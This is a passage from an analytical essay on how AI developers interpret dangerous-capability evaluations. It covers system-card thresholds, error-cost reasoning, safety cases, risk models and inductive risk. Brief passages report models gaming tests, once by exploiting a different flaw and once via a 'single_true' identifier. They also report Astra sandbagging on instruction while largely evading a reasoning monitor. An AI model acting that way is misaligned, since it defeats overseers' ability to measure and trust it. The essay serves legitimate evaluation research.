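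OpenAI released the model two days later but at first limited access to its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test conditions. The experts could step in for safety but could not give the model ideas, and the model could run up to 64 subagents at once. The browser attack took 29 hours, after which the experts found that the tested build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. The card also gives an example of why OpenAI distrusted the perfect ExploitBench score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

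Whether this meets the definition depends on the adjectives. The first condition requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the supervised tests that OpenAI describes in detail concern one browser and one operating system. Irregular, which tested Astra on real software and hardware, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, a result that is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. (Irregular's difficulty groups are also rough. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones.)

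To its credit, OpenAI printed Irregular's result in its card, but it did not explain how the result fits with the company's own tests. The findings may well be compatible, because OpenAI and Irregular could mean different things by "hardened" or have given the model different amounts of time. The published evidence shows that Astra can break into some hardened systems, but "many" is an inference. Calling Astra Critical was probably still right, because wrongly treating it as below the threshold could have been very harmful.

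### "Cannot rule out" and the cost of error

"We cannot rule it out" is literally true of almost any claim about a model, since no test brings a probability down to zero. A developer that acts on the phrase is implicitly claiming that the probability is too high to ignore. The threshold for "too high" depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold. If the developer treats the model as below the threshold, it makes a mistake with probability p, and this miss costs M. If it treats the model as above, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and this false alarm costs F. The expected costs are:

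- treating the model as below: p × M
- treating the model as above: (1 − p) × F

Treating the model as above the threshold has the lower expected loss when pM > (1 − p)F. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(F + M) > F, so the developer should treat it this way when p > F/(F + M).

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Treat as above the threshold when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
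| 2 times | 33% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Suppose two evaluators study the same results and both put the chance that the model is above the threshold at 20%. One thinks a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she uses a 10% cutoff and classifies the model as above the threshold. The other thinks a miss would be twice as bad, so he uses a 33% cutoff and classifies it as below. They already agree on the probability, so debating the test results would not resolve their disagreement.

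The same arithmetic shows how informative a test has to be to rule something out. To lower the probability from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9), the first evaluator needs a result that is 2.25 times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it. With a cutoff of 1%, she would need a result almost 25 times as likely, and a multiple-choice score will rarely be that informative.

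M is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm that the extra safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent half of the total harm, M is halved and a cut of 10% rises to about 18%. F includes delays, paused research and legitimate users whom the filters block. The developer bears much of F, while the public bears most of M, so a developer that counted only its own losses would set its cut too high.

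In August, a false alarm would have meant some weeks of restricted work on a model OpenAI had not released, so even a fairly low probability justified the pause. The formula also leaves out a third option, taking precautions while gathering more evidence. OpenAI did this and had a firmer answer 25 days later.

A reader of the August announcement couldn't tell whether OpenAI thought Critical capability was 5% or 60% likely. If OpenAI had written "we put the probability at about 20%, and we act on anything above 10%", people could have disputed the estimate and the threshold separately. Philosophers of science disagree, though, about how far evidence can be assessed without considering the consequences of error.

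### Labels given as a precaution

OpenAI has used precautionary labels in biology for some time. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, it "decided to treat" the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. It explained the general approach in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, conceding that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways" but arguing that the stakes justify acting early. This argument follows the error-cost rule but does not quantify it.

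For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran four tests related to the High threshold and set an indicative threshold for each, mostly at the 80th percentile of expert scores.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Open-ended questions on published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
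| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the threshold and concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". The tacit-knowledge test is one of the three only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score by 16 on a 60-question test. That is a sensible way to get an upper bound for a model that refuses a lot, and OpenAI explains it clearly. But it means that OpenAI applied precaution twice, first in the score and then in the label. On the raw scores, only two tests would have crossed the threshold, and OpenAI does not explain whether two would have been enough.

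The qualifier is easy to omit. In the introduction to the same part of the card, OpenAI writes that it "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, and it gives the Critical finding for cyber in the same sentence. When Astra's successor came out in November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) listed the biological and cyber ratings side by side, with no sign that one of them had begun as a precaution.

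A developer can also carry a precaution over from one model to the next. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities partly because it is more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had "conservatively treated" the same way. Since the protections already exist, wrongly treating a model as having these capabilities does little harm, so a low threshold makes sense.

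### Which results would have changed the conclusion

Critics of the 2025 model reports objected that readers couldn't tell what results would have led to a different conclusion. All three leading developers provided examples:

- OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but not what score would put them over. In cyber, it concluded that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, although one of them had solved 70%.
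- Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks to making weapons. It reported six multiple-choice tests and no score that would have counted as consistent.
- Anthropic had described a set of biology questions as saturated, meaning that models scored too high for it to distinguish between them, and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capability. When it reported on Claude 4, it wrote that the models were below the threshold on that test and left out the earlier warning.

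A report has a more serious problem than missing detail if no plausible score would have changed its conclusion. In that case, the scores did not support the conclusion, however well the evaluators ran the tests.

OpenAI has largely fixed this for biology. The Astra card gives thresholds for High and for each of the four tests that OpenAI now uses for Critical, three of which are new. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on predicting which variants of a virus shell would package properly, and at best 0.40 against 0.60 on predicting how mutations affect a human protein. It also fell short on the other two, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The thresholds are judgment calls. OpenAI writes of three of them that setting a threshold "is difficult", and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. But someone who thinks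 the first threshold should have been 0.50 can now point out that Astra scored above that.

For cyber, OpenAI gave no such numbers, so its first Critical label rests on an overall view of the evidence. In the contents list of the November card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI describes the biological evaluations as "used to assess" Critical capability and the cyber evaluations as "used to inform the assessment", so it is at least candid that the connection is looser for cyber. In the third category, AI self-improvement, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on debugging research experiments, below the threshold for High, but didn't give the threshold in the accompanying text. Two and a half months later, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in that category.

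The Anthropic card for Claude Opus 5 gives numerical benchmarks, but exceeding them doesn't settle whether the model crosses the CB-2 threshold. On one test relevant to CB-2, the model designed RNA sequences and beat the benchmark, which was set at the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. On another, it outperformed a specialized protein model at predicting which virus shells would assemble. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2.

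The conclusion is consistent with the scores, because Anthropic describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient". A model that failed them would probably be below CB-2, but one that passed might be on either side, so the conclusion about a model that passes has to rest on other evidence. Here it rested on evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5. In the main example, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind one target but not a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other. This is informative about how the two models work, but it is only three runs, and readers can't tell how many designs would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

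Anthropic defends this flexibility in its scaling policy, which now relies more on overall arguments about risk. The company says AI is developing too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### What STREAM asks for

The sixth category of the STREAM reporting standard, on interpreting results, directly addresses this problem. McCaslin and colleagues list five items, which a developer can cover once for all its tests. They wrote the standard for chemical and biological benchmarks but expect it to extend fairly easily to cyber, so it is reasonable to compare the Astra release with it.

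| What a report should include | The Astra release |
|---|---|
| Overall conclusions about capability or risk, connected to the evidence | Present in all categories, but with no stated rule connecting the cyber scores to the label |
| Conditions that would falsify the conclusions, and whether the evaluator registered them in advance | Numerical thresholds for biology, several of them preliminary, and a note that laboratory uplift studies could change the High label; none for cyber |
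| Predictions about performance in the near future | OpenAI is "beginning to prepare" for Critical capability in biology, but gives no date |
| Time allowed for interpreting the results before deployment | 27 days from the August announcement to release; AISI ran out of time for some of its tests |
| Notable disagreements over interpretation | Irregular's result on fully hardened targets, without an explanation of how it fits with OpenAI's |

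Registration in advance does the most to make a threshold credible. An evaluator who chooses the cut after seeing the score can always put it on the convenient side, perhaps without noticing. A developer could have registered a rule like this one before testing Astra (the numbers are only for illustration):

"We will classify the model as Critical if, without human help, it builds working exploits for at least three of five fully patched systems on a list held by AISI. If it succeeds against none of them after 200 hours on each, we will treat it as below Critical. If the result is in between, we will treat it as Critical until we have tested further."

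The last sentence turns "cannot rule out" into a stated policy that readers can criticize. If an outside body holds the list, the targets stay secret from attackers and the developer can't swap them later. Under this rule, one browser and one operating system would have put Astra in the middle group, and OpenAI would still have had to apply the same safeguards.

The time allowed for interpretation shows whether a surprising result could still have affected the release. SecureBio's preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, reached OpenAI early enough for it to supply an updated version before launch. Recording disagreement takes almost no effort. If two of nine reviewers had thought Astra's successes fell short of "many", a sentence on their reasons would have shown readers how close the decision was.

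### When the rules go stale

Evaluators have good reason to be wary of fixed rules, because a test becomes less informative as models approach its maximum score. OpenAI has retired both of the automated tests it used for the High cyber threshold because models had saturated them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for High biological capability. If a developer had based a fixed rule on any of these tests a year earlier, every new model might now trigger it.

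Tests can also turn out to be faulty. One of OpenAI's retired biology tests asked models to pick out the proteins that bind to a target from sets of five, without telling them how many in each set did. Some versions of Astra worked out that only one did from an identifier in the test environment that contained the phrase "single_true". The released Astra scored 0.0% on the same test, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a fixed rule based on this test would have classed Astra, the stronger model, as the safer one.

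A rule that clears a model for scoring low also depends on the model having tried. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, which is very different from choosing to underperform. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to, which weakens any rule such as "below 70%, therefore ruled out".

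These problems are reasons to date each rule and explain any changes to it. OpenAI set a good example with its retired biology tests by reporting the results one last time, with the old thresholds and an explanation of what had gone wrong. Anthropic's test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA past commercial screening shows why this is needed. In July, Anthropic defined "high concern" as evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. In its September card, the same label required success with all ten pathogens. There may be a good reason for the change, but it makes the label much harder to reach, and a reader who compared only the labels would miss it.

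Some thresholds avoid saturation because they don't depend on a test score. Anthropic would consider AI research substantially automated if, for example, AI capabilities advanced as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two, and automation could plausibly explain much of the difference. However, people could argue for a long time about what caused the acceleration, which would already be under way by the time anyone measured it. An equivalent threshold for biological risk would mean waiting for an attack, so evaluators of that risk will have to keep replacing their tests.

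## Arguing from a capability to a level of risk

Capability thresholds determine when a developer has to add safeguards, but not how much risk remains afterwards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), from the research group SaferAI, make this criticism in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, pointing out that companies' safety policies set limits on what a model can do but not on the risk itself. To reach a conclusion about risk, a report needs assumptions that connect capability to risk, which no test of the model can supply alone.

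| Assumption | Question to answer | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Who would use the model for this harm, and with what skills, money and equipment? | The people in trials are volunteers or contractors |
| Attempts | How many of them try in a year? | More people may try if they expect to succeed |
| Obstacle | Which step stops them now? | Attackers rarely publicize their failures |
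| Help | Does the model help at that step? | A test shows this only if it resembles the real step |
| Safeguards | How much of the help would filters, bans and access limits block? | This takes a separate test, against people trying to get around them |
| Alternatives | What can these actors already get from the web, other models or experts? | Evaluators have to run the same test on the alternatives |

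Developers often build their tests around a bottleneck, a step that stops most attackers, so the choice of bottleneck deserves particular scrutiny. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the practice. Experts name the bottleneck, and evaluators check whether the model removes it. If it doesn't, the developer can argue that the risk is low even without safeguards. But the experts may pick the wrong step. If they choose thinking up new biological threats, a model that is bad at this could still help attackers in ways nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses.

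Even when an evaluation targets the right obstacle, someone has to decide how much help from the model is too much. The Frontier Model Forum calls this one of the most challenging parts of the exercise. Developers can use expert performance as the threshold, but that assumes novices aren't dangerous enough to matter if the model raises them to somewhat below expert level.

### One finding, several levels of risk

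Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers attempt some kind of attack ten times a year, with a 0.1% chance of success each time. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. A developer then runs a trial in which people with its model succeed at one step of the work 2.5 times as often as people without it.

If this step is what stops real attackers, and the help benefits them as much as it did the participants, each attempt becomes 2.5 times as likely to succeed and the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.025. But real attackers may be more skilled than the participants, and nine in ten may already get past the step. Even help that got all of them past it would then raise the expected number only to 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.011.

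| Situation | Expected attacks a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.01 | |
| Model helps at the limiting step | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Model helps at a step most attackers already pass | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Limiting step, but safeguards remove 90% of the added risk | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Limiting step, but another tool already doubles the chance of success | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Limiting step, and the number of attempts also doubles | 0.05 | 0.04 |

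The same capability finding implies an added risk of between 0.001 and 0.04 attacks a year, depending on the assumptions. So two evaluators who agree completely about the trial could reasonably disagree about whether to release the model.

The middle column gives the absolute risk, which is the total from all causes. The last column gives the added risk, which is how much this model adds to that total. A health ministry deciding how many vaccines to stockpile needs the absolute risk, while a developer deciding whether to release the model mostly needs the added risk. CSIS recommends that evaluations measure the added risk by comparing the model with the tools an actor already has.

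However, judging each release by the risk it adds can hide a large cumulative increase. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the existing risk, the total grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, yet every developer can truthfully report a small addition. A fixed baseline, such as the one Anthropic uses for CB-2, avoids this problem.

Some measurements can support a comparison between models but not an estimate of absolute risk. The AI grader in *FUSE* ranked answers in broadly the same order as human experts but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. Its developers therefore use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

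### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into narrower claims and attaches evidence to the narrowest ones.

The main claim of *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) is that a hypothetical AI assistant doesn't increase a given type of risk above a set threshold. The paper assumes that the model would be dangerous without safeguards, so the case depends on the safeguards working.

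To support its argument, the developer estimates the risk without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. The added risk is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk without the assistant. The estimates rest on two curves, one for how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent and one for how much time novices are willing to spend. Hired testers then try to get past the safeguards, and the developer adds the hours this takes to the time a novice would need. The safeguards can therefore be breakable, as long as getting past them takes enough time that few novices would persist.

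The narrower claims give critics something to aim at. They include claims that:

- the test requests represent what attackers would ask for
- the hired testers are on average more competent than novice attackers
- the model behaves the same way under test as in real use
- the developer can fix a serious new weakness within about a month

Another claim is that the assistant creates this type of risk only by helping novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A reader who worries more about trained biologists can see that this is the claim they reject.

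Showing that the whole argument holds is much harder. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case for the claim that a model can't add to cyber risk. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%.

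This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and must all hold, so several separate lines of evidence for one claim would help. But a full safety case has many more than seven parts. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders explicitly to find flaws, which seems a better use of a safety case than treating it as near-proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) credits earlier work on AI safety cases with clarifying the risks of deployment, but argues that developers need to consider capabilities throughout a system's life.

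### Quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model replaces the claims with numbers and multiplies them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), also at SaferAI, built nine of these in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, each for a different kind of cyberattack. The basic formula is:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

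One approach splits an attack's chance of success into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts estimate a range for each factor, first without AI and then assuming attackers have a model that can solve a particular benchmark task. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to get a range for the total damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. The estimate fell in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, but the drop may be partly an artifact of the method. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the rest, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and it sometimes gave much narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which pulled the averages down.

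The nine human experts and Claude both estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The experts expected a far larger increase than Claude did, in some places more than ten times as large. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by less than 6% on average, but they disagreed about quantities that no capability test measures, such as the number of attackers and the damage. A better benchmark would therefore not have settled the disagreement, which could be seen only because the risk model kept these factors separate.

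The results have serious limits. No data connect a benchmark score to real-world harm, so the connection is entirely expert judgment. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which leaves out safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. (They represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set thresholds.)

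In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modeled an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a group of up to five people. His model has six inputs: the number of people of each type, what share could make a virus, how many would get caught or otherwise stopped, how many would try, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and to write a satisfactory attack plan.

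| | Without this AI capability | With it, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% interval) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' median for the yearly chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median for expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

In the model, the number of capable people rises about eleven-fold but the risk rises only seven-fold, largely because most of the newly capable people come from groups that are less likely to try than biology PhDs. Righetti also doubled the share of science graduates who would try, reasoning that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to work. That is plausible, but no uplift study could confirm it.

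The ratio looks sturdier than the absolute numbers. Righetti's interval for the risk without AI spans a factor of 70, yet his seven-fold increase is close to the six-fold increase implied by the medians of his 11 reviewers. (They had read his report, so this isn't independent confirmation.)

A modest difference in the inputs can still change whether the estimated harm counts as severe. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life, and concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The reviewers' medians give 6,000 added deaths, or about $53 billion by the same arithmetic, which would not meet the definition.

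### Gates and ladders

The CSIS account uses gates and ladders instead of numbers. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and equipment. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add others. A state weapons program may be missing only one or two rungs, while a novice may be missing most.

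CSIS applies this to an experiment from August 2026, in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. CSIS counts this as a new rung, but the researchers also needed expertise, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening. The result is therefore better evidence of what AI could do for a capable laboratory than for a novice.

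When a report argues that a model gives an actor a capability needed to cause harm, a critic can object that the actor already had it, that the model doesn't really supply it, or that the actor still lacks another one. These arguments are useful, and people can have them without training in statistics. But they address only how hard each capability is to reach. They leave out how many people try and how much damage they would do, so they can't establish a level of risk. They work better as a first draft of a safety case or a risk model. CSIS's list of things to measure also includes whether the same capability helps defenders, which SaferAI's cyber models don't yet cover in detail.

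### What experts expect if a capability arrives

Risk models depend heavily on expert judgment, so it matters how experts infer risk from a capability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a stated capability, and for other scenarios with added protections.

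| Scenario | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No stated capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

By these medians, the protections would remove about 89% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). Oddly, the experts considered a high test score at least as worrying as half of all non-experts being able to make a virus. The medians are noisy, but this suggests the experts didn't distinguish finely between scenarios in their estimates.

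Most respondents thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, then tested this with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The 0.3% estimate therefore included a forecast about AI progress that was already wrong. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if the capability arrives, can't think the capability is more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. This limit should hold for each person's estimates, though it doesn't have to hold for group medians. After April 2025, anyone who quoted 0.3% as the experts' view of the risk was quoting people who mostly thought the capability was years away.

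The risk isn't necessarily 1.5%. Experts who learn that a model has passed the test might raise their estimate, or they might decide that the test means less than they had thought. A later survey hints at the second reaction. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts after the o3 result was public, and the median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). But the survey defined an outbreak slightly differently, and some respondents may not have known about o3.

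The main purpose of the later survey was to forecast the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. Experts had underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test but overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

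After learning the results, most respondents left their estimates of outbreak risk unchanged or lowered them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This five-fold uplift raised the median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because respondents thought other obstacles would remain.

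These surveys are a strong argument for asking experts conditional questions, such as "How likely is an epidemic if AI can do this?" The answer reflects an expert's assumptions about how the capability could lead to an epidemic, while tests can show whether AI has the capability. An expert who answers only "How likely is an epidemic?" combines both judgments in one estimate, so readers can't tell which has gone out of date.

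### False precision

One could object that nobody knows these numbers. In the later survey, the middle half of respondents gave estimates from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that readers would not see if a report gave only the median of 0.3%. Officials who would question the phrase "low risk" might accept "0.3%" because it looks like a measurement.

SaferAI replies that describing risk in words is worse, because almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cyber damage. If a report predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly damage barely changes, the model was wrong, and its authors can work out which factor to correct. Published numbers also let experts find out where they disagree.

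This is persuasive for cyberattacks, which happen constantly, but less so for epidemics. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 86% if the yearly risk is 1.5%, and 97% if it is 0.3%, so a decade without one would hardly show which estimate was right.

Researchers can still check the intermediate numbers, and the laboratory trial checked one of them. Respondents' estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together after the trial, although by then they had also seen each other's forecasts. A report that gives numbers should include the full range and the separate factors, so that readers can replace any factor they doubt. If the authors can't defend a range, listing their assumptions in words is more honest than giving numbers.

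### Claims that capability tests can't support

A deeper objection is that evaluations can't support some conclusions about harm, however careful the arithmetic. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a test can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A risk model based on the 5% figure would have been badly wrong, and its confidence interval probably wouldn't have revealed the error.

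They also argue that testers may miss ways of causing harm that nobody has thought of, and that a misaligned model acting on its own might use its abilities better than its testers could.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart give a partial reply themselves. Evaluators only need to find what attackers could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. If the evaluators are more skilled than the attackers and can test a version that doesn't refuse requests, their failure to find a capability is evidence that attackers would fail too. This argument is stronger for amateurs than for states, and it no longer holds if attackers can download the weights and keep improving their methods after the test.

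The objection is also much weaker against claims that a model *is* dangerous than against claims that the risk is low. It applies to claims that safeguards keep the risk low, because testers who fail to get past a filter may have missed a way through. Clymer and colleagues address this by having testers keep trying after release and having the developer update the risk estimate as the testers find new weaknesses.

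There is no comparable remedy for unforeseen threats. Murray and colleagues concede that their method can't handle entirely new kinds of attack, and Righetti's model covers only lone attackers and very small groups. A developer that has modeled one route to harm can publish a risk estimate for that route, but to conclude that the overall risk is low, it must also assume that the routes nobody modeled add little risk.

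## How far measurement can be free of judgments about harm

Reporting capability findings apart from risk judgments assumes that evaluators can measure a model without first deciding which harms matter and how much. Philosophers of science have debated whether science can work that way since the late 1940s, focusing on inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Mistakes in capability testing could be harmful because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, companies and governments partly rely on these tests for highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

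### Three positions on inductive risk

The classic argument comes from Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, then so is making ethical judgments. (The error-cost rule for "cannot rule out" puts the same idea into numbers.)

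Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and letting others decide whether to accept it. In his view, a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and must still judge whether the evidence for it is strong enough, given how serious a mistake would be.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, still defended the reply that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will serve one of them badly. Always applying the doctor's standard, for example, would make the vet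 throw away usable vaccine. If the laboratory instead reports a 1% chance of live virus, each can decide whether to use the batch. Jeffrey concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all.

He acknowledged that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it looks little like actual science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confidence. He answered Rudner's objection by saying that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he thought the objection was one of the weightiest and allowed that the difficulties with his view might be fatal.

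Jeffrey's approach suits capability reports because their readers face different decisions. Evaluators can rarely offer a credible probability, but they can report counts. AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts lets each reader decide whether that is too many. Rudner's objection still applies, because AISI had to accept that its logs were right and that the runs were fair. But an error there is unlikely, so its possible consequences hardly affect that judgment. The objection is much stronger against the claim that "the model can attack small company networks", which goes well beyond the ten runs.

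Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) poses the most serious challenge to Jeffrey. She argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. Decision-makers never see most of these choices, so they can't apply their own values to them.

Her main example is a 1978 study of the pollutant dioxin, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years. Pathologists classified the same liver slides from the female rats three times. The table gives the number of rats they judged to have liver tumors.

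| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978, original study | 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the highest dose, the count fell from 34 to 18 between the first and last readings, although the slides were the same. The seven pathologists in 1990 had a new classification system meant to make such judgments clearer, but they still had to settle cases by majority vote. Treating every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer and may lead regulators to loosen their limits, as Maine did after the 1990 reading, while treating every one as cancer may cause needless regulation. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences have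 to weigh them.

Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would not have fully solved this, because the visible liver damage at the two higher doses would still have revealed the dose. Most of the borderline cases were in those two groups.

Interpreting the counts raised the same problem. The lowest dose caused no statistically significant increase in tumors, which might mean it was safe. But if that dose gave an extra 1 rat in 100 a tumor, a group of 50 would contain no extra cases about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Countries that assumed a safe dose existed set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't. AI evaluators face a similar choice when a model fails every run of a test.

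In Douglas's account, values help determine how much evidence to demand for a claim, but they can't substitute for evidence, and wanting the claim to be true is no reason to believe it.

Douglas's argument is convincing, but her example shows its limits. In all three readings, the two higher doses produced significantly more tumors than no dose. The pathologists' choices therefore affected how dangerous dioxin looked, but not whether it appeared to cause tumors in these rats. Her reply to Jeffrey also depends on the choices being hidden. Because someone kept the slides, a regulator can compare all three readings once they are public and pick one, or ask for a fourth. Repeating the experiment would have meant dosing new rats for two years, and Douglas puts the cost of such a study at roughly $3 million for 200 rats.

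Disclosure has practical limits, because advisers can't pass on everything they know. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, on pragmatic grounds that include the form in which they have to communicate. Evaluators are in this position when a safety policy recognizes only "High" and "below High". They have to choose one of those labels for a result in between, however carefully they describe it elsewhere.

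### The same choices in capability testing

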